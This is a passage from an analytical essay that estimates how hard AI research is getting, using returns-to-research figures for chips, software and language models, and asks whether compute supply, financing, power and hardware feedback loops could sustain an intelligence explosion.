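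Later work supports parts of the finding. J. Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, August 2026) discusses mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues had counted this design as a constant twofold gain. Tillman cites two studies in which the gain rises with scale, though their estimates of its size differ. One estimates a 7-fold gain for runs of 10^22 operations, and the other a 20-fold gain for runs of 10^20.

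Using an earlier version of the results by Gundlach and colleagues, Tillman also estimates that if compute had been held at 10^18 operations per run, training efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every 7. Almost all of that slower progress would have come from the transformer.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes most progress at the frontier to compute, which grew nearly 5,000-fold in its sample, while algorithmic improvements shared across the industry contributed only a 7.5-fold gain. But the largest efficiency gains were below the frontier, where the compute needed to reach a modest level of capability fell by up to 8,000-fold. This would be surprising if nearly all gains depended on scale. Some of these gains may still depend on scale indirectly, for example when a company trains a small model on the output of a large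 one.

A cleaner test would compare how much capability rises over time at several fixed training budgets. If gains depend on scale, capability should rise more at larger budgets. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes this test but leaves it for future work.

Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithmic quality and training compute. Once algorithmic quality exceeds compute, capability equals compute squared, so fivefold growth in compute raises capability 25-fold. If compute then stops growing, even a brilliant automated researcher can't raise capability any further. They also give a reason to doubt that AI must work this way. Laboratories may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected more compute each year. If compute were scarce, they would look harder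 for algorithms that work well in small runs. Tillman adds that past gains at small scale are a poor guide to what researchers might find at scales nobody has reached.

For the fourth-power example, suppose that research ability doubles with every 70-fold increase in training compute, in addition to whatever new research achieves. Intelligence then grows at a rate a, where

a = (g + a)/4 + 0.16g.

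The first term is the contribution of research, and the second is the contribution of scale. If compute grows fivefold a year, intelligence grows 2.4-fold a year, compared with 1.71-fold under the simple rule. If near-frontier experiments keep research at a constant speed, the first term fades towards zero, but scale alone still raises intelligence by 30% a year (arithmetic). The 70-fold figure is an assumption and may be optimistic, because larger models usually need more chips to run, which offsets some of the gain in research per copy.

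## How hard AI progress has measured so far

Researchers infer the difficulty exponent k, which can't be observed directly, by comparing how fast a technology has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. In the best-known case, computer chips, growing effort has kept up with rising difficulty for half a century.

### Chips and the wider economy

Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Density doubled about 20 times over that period, so each doubling needed only about 15% more researchers than the one before. Under cubic difficulty, each would have needed eight times as much research as the one before. These figures imply that, for transistor density, k is about 0.2 and r, the returns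 to research, is about 5.

Eth and Davidson's article for Forethought cites similar figures based on spending. Over the long run, the cost of computing power halved about seven times for each doubling of total spending on hardware research. For GPUs, the chips that most AI runs on, it halved about five times per doubling between 2006 and 2022. They warn that both figures may be somewhat too high.

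Chips therefore show that growing effort can make up for rising difficulty, but not that it can do so when difficulty rises steeply. The exponent of 0.2 also describes transistor density, and a chip with twice as many transistors isn't necessarily twice as useful for designing the next chip.

Difficulty looks to rise much more steeply in the American economy as a whole. Bloom and his colleagues estimated r for total productivity, the output that a country gets from given amounts of labour and capital, at about 0.32, assuming that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. That makes k about 3.1, which is close to cubic. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) of Epoch AI get a similar answer by dividing the growth rate of productivity by that of research effort. From 1948 to 2014, these rates were 1.41% and 5.15% a year, so r was about 0.27 and k about 3.7. The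 k of 3.2 implied by *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lies between these two estimates.

### How researchers estimate the returns

This division gives a reasonable answer when effort and efficiency have both grown exponentially for long enough. Erdil and colleagues call it the naive method, suitable for rough estimates. They also develop statistical methods that allow for random jumps in progress. Deciding what to count as effort remains a problem with every method.

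Research effort on chess programs could mean the work of the few people behind the leading programs, or of everyone who does research on game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group often grows much faster because it starts from almost nothing, and faster growth in effort means a lower r for the same progress. Bloom and his colleagues wanted to include the falling price of artificial light in their study, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed to it and they could not tell whose research to count. For the economy as a whole, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the average earnings of men with at least four years of higher education, although a graduate in 1949 was a rather different worker from one in 2015.

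More years of data add little information about how much of the difficulty is really duplication. American productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 67 annual figures are only about as informative on this question as three independent ones. Researchers can still estimate r well, because it depends only on the ratio of the two growth rates. A more worrying finding is that, in many fields, no available measure of effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference.

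The most detailed software example is Stockfish, a free, frequently updated chess program. Erdil and colleagues tracked how much less computation it needed to play at a given strength between 2013 and 2024. Measuring computation avoids the problem with Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. The researchers estimate r at 0.83, which makes k about 1.2. The biggest single improvement came in 2020, when the developers added a neural network, so a study ending in 2019 would have missed it.

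Epoch's researchers made rougher estimates for several other kinds of software, and Ho and Whitfill made one for language models. The table lists these estimates with the figures for chips and the economy. The ranges are published or implied statistical intervals, and their confidence levels vary. The last column is 1/r.

| What improved | r | Range | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | 5 | | 0.2 |
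| Programs for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 | | 0.3 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 0.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed | 1.6 | | 0.6 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | 0.7 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 1.2 |
| American productivity | 0.32 | | 3.1 |

Cubic difficulty would mean r = 0.33, and all the central estimates for software are far from that value. Of the software ranges shown, only the one for linear programming, a standard method for allocating limited resources, is wide enough to include 0.33.

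Eth and Davidson start from several of these figures and add a crude estimate for algorithms in general. The typical family of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That gives r = 4, which they advise taking with "an especially large grain of salt".

They then make three adjustments. Most of the estimates count only the compute needed to train a system to a given standard and leave out gains from better prompts, tools and fine-tuning, which might as much as double r. New abilities, which efficiency figures mostly miss, might plausibly double it again. With these additions, their best guess for r is about 1 to 4. They lower this to about 0.5 to 2 for an explosion on fixed hardware, because past researchers had more compute for experiments every year. That range corresponds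 to k between 0.5 and 2.

The adjustments are informed guesses, and each is as large as the differences between many of the estimates in the table. But even if we only halve the image recognition figure and leave out the two upward adjustments, r would be 0.7 and k about 1.4 (arithmetic).

### Efficiency and capability

All these estimates treat AI labour as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak system can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible for AI research and instead divides the research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research AI produces per unit of compute on the tasks it can do. Tadepalli holds the number of human researchers and the amount of compute fixed, and assumes that more work on one task only partly makes up for less work on another.

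Neither kind of progress can keep research accelerating without the other. If AI could do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would make research only about six times as fast, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370 times (calculated from Tadepalli's central assumptions).

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough compute to run the equivalent of 4,000 more. Its research can become at most five times as fast, no matter how many tasks AI learns to do, because each newly automated task takes compute away from the others. If the number of chips is fixed, only better efficiency can enlarge the AI workforce. In the long run, the pace of research therefore depends on whichever is slower, progress in automating tasks or progress in efficiency.

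Each has its own return, and research accelerates by itself only if both returns are above 1. Tadepalli calculates the return for efficiency by dividing the continuous growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86). At these rates, efficiency grows 2.5-fold and staff 2.4-fold each year. The return is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to estimate because nobody has published a complete list of AI research tasks and how many of them AI can do. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to extra compute. Converting a longer horizon into a share of tasks requires knowing how working hours are divided between short and long tasks. In the central estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only humans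 could do before. The estimated capability return is 3.45, and 95% of results fall between 0.60 and 8.22 in simulations that vary the inputs.

The return of 3.45 depends heavily on two inputs. The 60% figure rests on 15 tasks that take skilled people more than four hours. The longest took 18.5 hours, while a real research project can last months. Fitting to tasks longer than one hour instead lowers the return to about 1.4. Assuming that no work on one task can replace work on another lowers it by almost as much, and both changes together lower it to about 0.5 (arithmetic). The median across the simulations is 2.01, below 3.45, because Tadepalli's central values for these two inputs are in the more favourable half of their ranges.

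Both returns are above 1 in 49% of the simulated draws, so AI progress accelerates by itself in about half of them. Only the capability return is above 1 in another 37%, only the efficiency return is in 7%, and neither is in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli says the 49% is not a probability of an intelligence explosion, because the input ranges were chosen to cover the published evidence. A more robust result is that efficiency is slower than capability in 80% of draws.

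Cubic difficulty corresponds to r = 0.33, which is below both intervals. The efficiency interval corresponds to k between 0.4 and 2.2, with a central value of 0.9. Even at the top of that range, the growth rule implies that fivefold annual growth in compute would raise intelligence about 3.7-fold a year, compared with 1.71-fold in the fourth-power example.

But Tadepalli's model includes compute only for running AI researchers, not for training or experiments, so its intervals don't cover the possibility that a shortage of experiments holds research back. The data also come from different periods, with staff growth mostly from late 2022 onwards and three of the four estimates of efficiency progress starting in 2012. Progress could be faster than in the model, which counts better-than-human research judgement only as greater efficiency on existing tasks.

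### Rates of algorithmic progress

Efficiency progress is by far the largest source of uncertainty in Tadepalli's results. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerate by themselves, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%.

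Published estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. The next table shows each estimate divided by the same growth in research staff, 2.4-fold a year (arithmetic).

| Measure of efficiency | Gain per year | r | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.36 | 0.7 |
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed performance | 2.7 times | 1.15 | 0.9 |
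| Training time to match GPT-2's prediction error | 2.5 times | 1.09 | 0.9 |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed performance | 2.5 times | 1.07 | 0.9 |
| Language-model training, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 times | 0.10 | 10 |

The first row comes from a study of prices for openly available models, adjusted to remove the effect of cheaper hardware. It measures what matters most for running AI researchers, but over a short period and with a wide margin of error, from 1.5 to 6.8 times a year. The second row comes from 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The third, a 700-fold improvement between 2019 and 2026, comes from Cunningham and colleagues.

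The last row uses the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues. Excluding the transformer and other changes that help more in larger runs leaves only a 2.6-fold efficiency gain from 2012 to 2023. If that were all research had achieved, difficulty would rise with roughly the tenth power of efficiency, far more steeply than with the cube.

That reading is doubtful because it leaves out the work of discovering the transformer. It also describes progress at a fixed scale of training, but the scale has kept growing.

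Tadepalli's interval, however, doesn't show how much depends on this estimate. The simulation averages four of the rates above (all but the GPT-2 one), with half the weight on running costs, then draws from a single distribution centred on that average. The resulting range, 0.42 to 2.02 in continuous rates, excludes the 0.09 that went into the average. If the simulation instead picked one of the four sources at random, using the same weights, difficulty would be steeper than cubic in about one in six draws. Efficiency returns would still exceed 1 in about 57% of draws, close to Tadepalli's 56% (own calculation).

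Some reported rates are much higher. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level. But these drops also reflect cheaper hardware, changes in pricing, and companies' use of extra training compute to produce small models that are cheap to run, so they are weak evidence of how hard research is.

The measure of effort matters as much as the rate of progress. The next table keeps efficiency growing 2.5-fold a year and changes only the measure of effort (arithmetic).

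| What counts as research effort | Growth per year | r | k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23 times | 4.4 | 0.2 |
| Staff at frontier laboratories | 2.4 times | 1.07 | 0.9 |
| Frontier staff and experimental compute, weighted by cost | 3.2 times | 0.80 | 1.3 |
| Compute alone, growing fivefold | 5 times | 0.57 | 1.7 |
| Compute multiplied by efficiency | 12.5 times | 0.36 | 2.7 |

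The last row measures effort the same way the growth rule does. It would describe the past correctly if progress had come from experiments, which need less compute as algorithms improve, and the number of researchers had hardly mattered. Someone who believes experiments drive AI research can therefore get nearly cubic difficulty from ordinary efficiency figures. Counting gains in ability that those figures miss would lower k.

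### Why present measurements cannot settle the long run

All these estimates measure difficulty only over the range of ability that AI has already covered. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that whether growth becomes infinite by a finite date depends on the rate of improvement across the whole range, because fast growth at some levels can make up for slow growth at others. He also points out that a process can closely follow an exponential at first and still level off later, if the limiting factor starts out very small.

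The same applies to k. Suppose the total effort to reach intelligence I is I + I⁴/1,000,000. At level 10, the second term adds only 0.1% to the total, and the measured exponent would be 1.003. The exponent works out to 2.5 at level 100 and 4.0 at level 1,000. Someone who measured carefully during the first tenfold gain would have no useful warning of the fourth-power law that follows.

Eth and Davidson see no reason for the physical limits that would eventually lower r to lie just above the human level. They infer that if research is fully automated early, a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely, because r will have had less time to fall. Another discovery like the transformer could also lower the exponent for a while.

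### Evidence from 2026

Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how much AI already speeds up the research that improves it, using the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure AI's capability. In their model, better algorithms make the next improvement harder to find, but they also make AI more capable, which speeds up the search. The second effect outweighs the first if each extra point on the index raises the productivity of AI research by at least 15%. They estimate from reported gains in engineers' productivity that the increase has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared.

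Those figures imply that the feedback offsets about three fifths of the added difficulty. That isn't enough for AI progress to accelerate by itself, but Cunningham and colleagues find ample evidence that the return per point has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Their threshold also assumes that compute and human labour stay fixed.

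The 9% looks high when compounded. At Epoch's recent trend of 14 points a year, a 9% gain per point works out to AI research becoming about 3.3 times as productive every year, and the 15% threshold would require a sevenfold gain. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that delegating work to AI is speeding up its development of AI, but it has found no sustained twofold acceleration. Naam makes a similar argument in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026), where he reads OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

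Neither observation rules out a smaller acceleration, and a 50% speed-up would matter a great deal though it falls below Anthropic's threshold. Engineers may also overestimate how much AI helps them, or they may write code faster while experiments take as long as before.

The remaining possibility is that research effort really has grown that fast, but rising difficulty has offset it. If productivity grew 3.3-fold a year on top of 2.4-fold growth in staff, and efficiency improved only 2.5-fold a year, k would be about 2.2 (arithmetic). That is steeper than most of the software estimates but less steep than cubic.

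## How fast compute can grow

The examples so far use fivefold annual growth in compute, which is an estimate for training the largest language models. The world's supply of AI chips grows more slowly, so training compute can keep growing that fast only while a few laboratories take a rising share of the supply.

### Does fivefold still hold?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives a rate of 4.1-fold a year for the most notable AI models since 2010.

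The evidence is good up to early 2025 and thin after that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) states that Epoch has little data on the training of more recent closed models. In July 2026, the largest run that Epoch AI knew of was still xAI's Grok 4, released a year earlier, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. If the earlier trend had continued, the largest run would have reached 2.5 × 10^27 by then (arithmetic), and a company may have done a run that large without announcing it. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives two temporary reasons for a pause in very large runs of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training: companies ran out of chips, and researchers found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

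A laboratory's total compute is easier to estimate and closer to what the growth rule needs. Epoch AI measures it in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI had about 100,000 at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025, so its compute grew roughly fourfold a year. The world's stock of compute tripled in 2025. Chip sales, measured by computing power, have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

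| What is growing | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5 times |
| OpenAI's total compute | 2023 to 2025 | About 4 times |
| Largest single data centre | Since August 2024 | 3.3 times |
| World stock of AI compute | 2025 | 3 times |
| Computing power of new chips sold | Since 2024 | 2.5 times |

The data-centre figure is calculated from Epoch AI's finding that the record doubles every seven months. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock will come to grow at the same rate, since recent purchases soon make up most of the stock. For k = 4, the growth rule then gives a 36% annual gain in intelligence, compared with 59% for fourfold growth and 71% for fivefold.

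OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15 to 20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20% and the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, they will need all of it by spring 2028 if their own compute grows fivefold a year, or by mid-2029 if it grows fourfold (arithmetic). A single training run can grow further. All the AI chips operating at the end of 2025, running for three months at 40% of their top speed, could have done about 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times what training Grok 4 took (arithmetic). So training runs could stay on trend for some years after the laboratories' total compute has fallen below its trend, but only by taking chips away from experiments, AI researchers and customers.

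### Spending, better chips and longer runs

Training compute grows because companies spend more and because each dollar buys more compute. Epoch AI estimates that each year the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5-fold and the performance of AI chips per dollar rises 1.49-fold. The product is 5.2-fold growth a year, close to the measured fivefold.

Performance per dollar has grown unevenly. According to Epoch AI, it was almost flat from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The 90% interval for its average growth is 36 to 66% a year. Part of the price is Nvidia's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e, priced at what Google pays its manufacturing partner, delivers 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at its selling price (arithmetic). Tougher competition could therefore make compute cheaper, but only until the profit margins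 are gone.

Epoch AI also split the growth by physical cause. For large models released since 2018, it found that the number of chips per run grew 1.69-fold a year, the length of a run 1.53-fold and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. The three rates multiply to about 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 measured directly, because many models lack data on one or more of these factors.

Longer runs occupy the same chips for more time without adding to a laboratory's computing power, so this part of the growth shouldn't count towards C in the growth rule. It will also end soon, because a longer run has to start earlier to finish by a given date, and it then uses older algorithms and chips. If these together improve at a continuous rate s, a run of length T achieves an amount proportional to T × e^(−sT), which is largest when T = 1/s. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware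 1.35-fold. That makes s about 1.40 and the best length 8.6 months (arithmetic), which matches Epoch's estimate.

Training runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. If that trend continues, they will reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer, compute growth would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, unless companies added chips faster to compensate. Recursive self-improvement would shorten the best run length further. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, the best length would be 4.6 months by simple calculation.

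### What limits the supply

Rising spending is the largest source of compute growth and the hardest to sustain. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026, and that even this would not buy enough compute to meet demand. Epoch AI, which also counts other companies, expects AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion, almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers' investment has been growing about 70% a year. With performance per dollar improving 49% a year, that is enough for compute purchases to grow 2.5-fold a year.

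Suppose investment in compute is $1 trillion in 2026 and performance per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year. For compute purchases to grow 2.5-fold a year, investment must reach about $8 trillion in 2030. For purchases to grow fivefold a year, investment must reach $38 trillion in 2029 and $127 trillion in 2030, more than the world economy now produces in a year. Fivefold annual growth can't last until 2030 unless AI makes the economy much larger or chips much cheaper.

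AI revenue is still far below investment. Anthropic's annualised revenue passed $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's passed $25 billion by February. Together, these equal about 7% of the year's AI investment. The hyperscalers can draw on other businesses, but Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a June 2026 finding that, by the third quarter, five of the largest spenders were on course to invest more than their operations brought in. They would then need savings or outside money to keep expanding.

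Outside money has been easy to get so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses as its test case the $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced when it had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue, and traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. Investors committed $34.5 billion for chips, and the chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of this debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% on most of the guaranteed debt. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres, with Google supporting the rent.

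Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which is fair for projects costing tens of billions of dollars. Broadcom and its partners already plan to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same cost per gigawatt, that would take up to about $900 billion of debt (arithmetic). But the guarantors also profit from the chip orders they guarantee payment for. If AI revenue fell short of expectations, their own sales would drop just as lenders asked them to pay.

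Electricity takes longer to arrange than a loan. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its compute grew about 17-fold over those two years, so compute per watt improved by about a third a year (arithmetic). AI worldwide uses tens of gigawatts, roughly as much as New York State. Starting from an assumed 30 gigawatts in 2026, with the same efficiency gains, fivefold annual growth in compute would require about 5,800 gigawatts in 2030, well above the world's current average output of about 3,500. Annual growth of 2.5-fold would require about 360 (arithmetic), which is large but conceivable.

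Building a gigawatt data centre takes about two years, and a developer first needs a site with power. Epoch AI points out that such a site has things an empty piece of land lacks: a large grid connection, completed technical work on that connection, permits and equipment. This is why Anthropic's programme is spread over five sites, none larger than 430 megawatts. By using several developers and regional power markets, the company can build in parallel instead of waiting for one enormous connection.

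Chip factories take longer to build than data centres, and they have to produce memory as well as processors. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) finds that the speed of 16-bit calculations on Nvidia's chips doubled every 1.43 years, but that their memory's size and bandwidth doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years. To run a language model, a chip must keep reading the model's parameters from memory, so faster arithmetic helps little if memory lags behind.

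Recent data give less cause for concern. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute had grown 2.6-fold. The first figure comes from an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, so these seem to have improved most in recent systems, having been the weakest parts of older ones. Running AI researchers is agent work, so the potential supply of AI labour may have grown as fast as agent capacity. But one year of data cannot establish a trend, and training and experiments still need raw compute.

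### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch's dashboard suggests that the trends behind the growth in training compute will continue through 2030. According to a summary reposted by Human Progress, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the power needs and hardware costs of the leading systems doubled every year. On that trend, the largest system in 2030 would use 9 gigawatts and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The largest sites were approaching one gigawatt in 2026, so four more annual doublings would take them to nearly 16 gigawatts in 2030, well above that forecast. OpenAI expects its total capacity to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

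Some data centre plans with target dates imply slower growth. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest data centre known in November 2026, has a capacity of 1.5 million H100 equivalents, and Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by January 2028. If nobody opens a larger site first, these figures give a doubling time of almost eleven months for the largest data centre's capacity, instead of seven.

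Epoch AI made the most careful case for a slowdown in May 2026. Once the leading labs use most of the world's AI compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total supply. To keep compute growing fourfold a year after that, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch thinks this is possible only if AI starts to accelerate economic growth dramatically. It doesn't expect progress to stop in 2029, because companies that stop increasing their investment still add chips every year, and the chips still improve.

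These forecasts are compatible for about the next two years. Four- or fivefold growth at the leading laboratories could last until about 2028, because they can still take a larger share of the supply. After that, the evidence favours 2.5-fold growth or less, unless AI itself changes how fast the world can make and power chips.

### Feedback through hardware

AI could increase the supply of compute by designing better chips or by building more of them. In Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill treat these as two feedback loops, alongside the loop in which AI improves its own software.

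In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, the manufacturer TSMC and the machine builder ASML. Existing factories then make better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. In the chip-production loop, robots also take over the physical work, from mining raw materials to building and running the factories. The table gives the authors' estimates, which they call very rough. The probabilities apply to each loop on its own and leave out obstacles such as regulation or war.

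| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Room for growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, to train a model | 50% | About 10^12 times |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and make chips | 65% | About 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 80% | About 10^5 times on Earth |

Davidson and his colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 90% with all three loops running. The loops with the best odds are therefore the slowest. They expect companies to automate software research first, because it is entirely virtual and AI laboratories can produce the training data themselves. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge learned through apprenticeship. Chip production needs robots, and progress in robotics has been slow. In their "gradual" scenario, AI progress at first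 continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace and speeds up only as all three loops start running.

Optimism about chips comes from past hardware research, where each doubling of cumulative effort yielded roughly five doublings of performance per dollar. If spending on chips is constant, compute therefore grows as about the fifth power of cumulative research, while intelligence grows as its k-th root. The rate of research is proportional to compute times intelligence, so progress accelerates whenever the two exponents add up to more than 1. With k = 4, AI software contributes 0.25, so hardware needs to contribute only a little more than 0.75, compared with about 5 in the past. Steep difficulty in AI research would therefore not prevent a runaway as long as chips stayed anywhere near as easy to improve as they have been.

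This calculation overestimates how fast compute can grow. The historical figure partly reflects rising investment in research equipment, which AI labour alone would not supply. Davidson and his colleagues also expect returns to fall as chips approach physical limits. Finally, the calculation assumes that every improved design replaces all older chips at once.

The argument for chip production is that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. If the robots also improve, output more than doubles. Scarce raw materials could keep output from doubling, but historically innovation has more than made up for scarcity. That seems right in the long run, but we can infer little from it about the first decade, when most of the robots don't yet exist.

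### How strongly AI must raise chip output

Suppose that the compute added each year grows as I^q, so dC/dt is proportional to I^q. For intelligence to grow at a steady percentage rate, compute has to rise as I^(k−1). When intelligence grows exponentially, the yearly additions do too, and the total stock soon rises in proportion to them, as I^q. The two match when

q = k − 1.

For k = 4, yearly additions of compute must rise with the cube of intelligence, so chip output must increase eightfold each time intelligence doubles. If q is less than k − 1, intelligence grows as t^(2/(k−1−q)), which is t^(2/(3−q)) for k = 4.

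| q, for k = 4 | Growth of intelligence |
|---|---|
| 0 | As the two-thirds power of time |
| 1 | Linear |
| 2 | As the square of time |
| 3 | Exponential |
| Above 3 | Infinite in finite time |

Growing compute as the cube of intelligence is less demanding than it sounds, because AI labour grows too. By the time intelligence has doubled, there are eight times as many chips to run it on, so AI labour has grown 16-fold. That increase in labour must raise chip output eightfold, or by 68% for each doubling. In general, chip output must grow as AI labour to the power (k−1)/k, which is below 1 for any finite k (arithmetic). If robots can build in proportion to their numbers, chip output grows fast enough however steeply AI research gets harder. If shortages of factories, materials or permits mean that doubling labour raises output by only 41%, intelligence grows as t^1.5 when k = 4. Its percentage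 growth rate then falls over time, but intelligence still rises without limit.

The result is more dramatic if AI raises the percentage growth rate of compute. Suppose that this rate is proportional to intelligence. Compute grows fivefold a year at level 1, 25-fold at level 2 and 125-fold at level 3. The equations then have the solution

dI/dt = (1.61/k) × I²,

which reaches infinity k/1.61 years after passing level 1. That is 2.5 years for k = 4, 6.2 years for k = 10 and 62 years for k = 100 (arithmetic). A higher exponent delays the runaway without preventing it.

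Intelligence reaches infinity in finite time if its percentage growth rate rises with any positive power of intelligence, however small. If the rate rises only with the logarithm of intelligence, the result is close to a case Ord analyses in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where the growth rate increases exponentially but the level stays finite at every date.

No real supply chain could follow these equations for long. Two years after passing level 1 in the k = 4 case, intelligence would be at about 5.1 and compute would be growing more than 3,000-fold a year (arithmetic). The equations assume that a better chip design adds computing power as soon as someone thinks of it, and that this power immediately contributes to the next design. In reality, a company first has to change its production lines, make the chips, install them in a data center and connect it to a power supply.

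### Generation time

Ord's paper shows how much this delay matters. He numbers the rounds of a feedback loop and writes T_n for the length of the n-th round, which he calls the generation time. Capability rises by a finite amount in each round. His theorem states that capability becomes infinite by a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total;
- the gains in capability, added up over all rounds, have no upper limit.

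The first condition allows infinitely many rounds to fit into a finite time, and the second ensures that capability grows without limit over those rounds. Both are needed. If every round takes at least a day, only finitely many can finish by any given date, so capability stays finite even if every round squares it. But if the rounds shorten fast enough, even small, shrinking gains can be enough. Rounds of length 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on finish within two units of time, while rounds of length 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on take forever (arithmetic).

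Ord's main example is a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the mathematical theory of machine learning. Computing speed had been doubling at regular intervals. If AI systems did the research behind this trend, each doubling would also double the speed of the researchers, so the next would take half as long. If the first doubling took two years, the next ones would take 1 year, 6 months, 3 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into four years. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, later showed that even without regular doubling, infinitely many generations of machines fit into a finite time if the n-th generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

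Rising difficulty at the rate seen in chip research hardly changes Solomonoff's result. If each doubling takes 15% more research than the last, as with transistors since the 1970s, the endpoint moves from 4 years to 4.7 (arithmetic). The model leaves out the time that thinking cannot shorten. Suppose that making and installing a new generation of chips takes at least three months. The doublings then take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, 3 months and so on. Growth speeds up for less than four years and then settles at 16-fold a year. This is still far more than fivefold, so a three-month minimum prevents infinite growth but still allows enough compute for k = 4. With a one-year minimum, however, compute only doubles annually, and the growth rule gives a 26% annual gain in intelligence (arithmetic).

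Factories and power plants are much closer to the second case today. Fivefold annual growth multiplies compute by 29 over the 2.1 years it takes to build a gigawatt data centre, and by 125 over a three-year factory project. To keep up that pace, a loop in which AI builds all of its own hardware would have to expand by that factor in every round.

Compute has grown so fast despite these delays because the AI industry began as a very small part of the economy. It could buy from existing factories, connect to existing grids and attract workers and money from elsewhere. Construction projects also overlap, so companies can open new sites every month even though each takes years. But this overlap doesn't shorten the loop, because the AI that will run in a data centre opening today didn't help build it. As AI investment approaches several per cent of world output, less outside capacity remains,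 and the pace depends more on how quickly the hardware industry can use its own output to expand.

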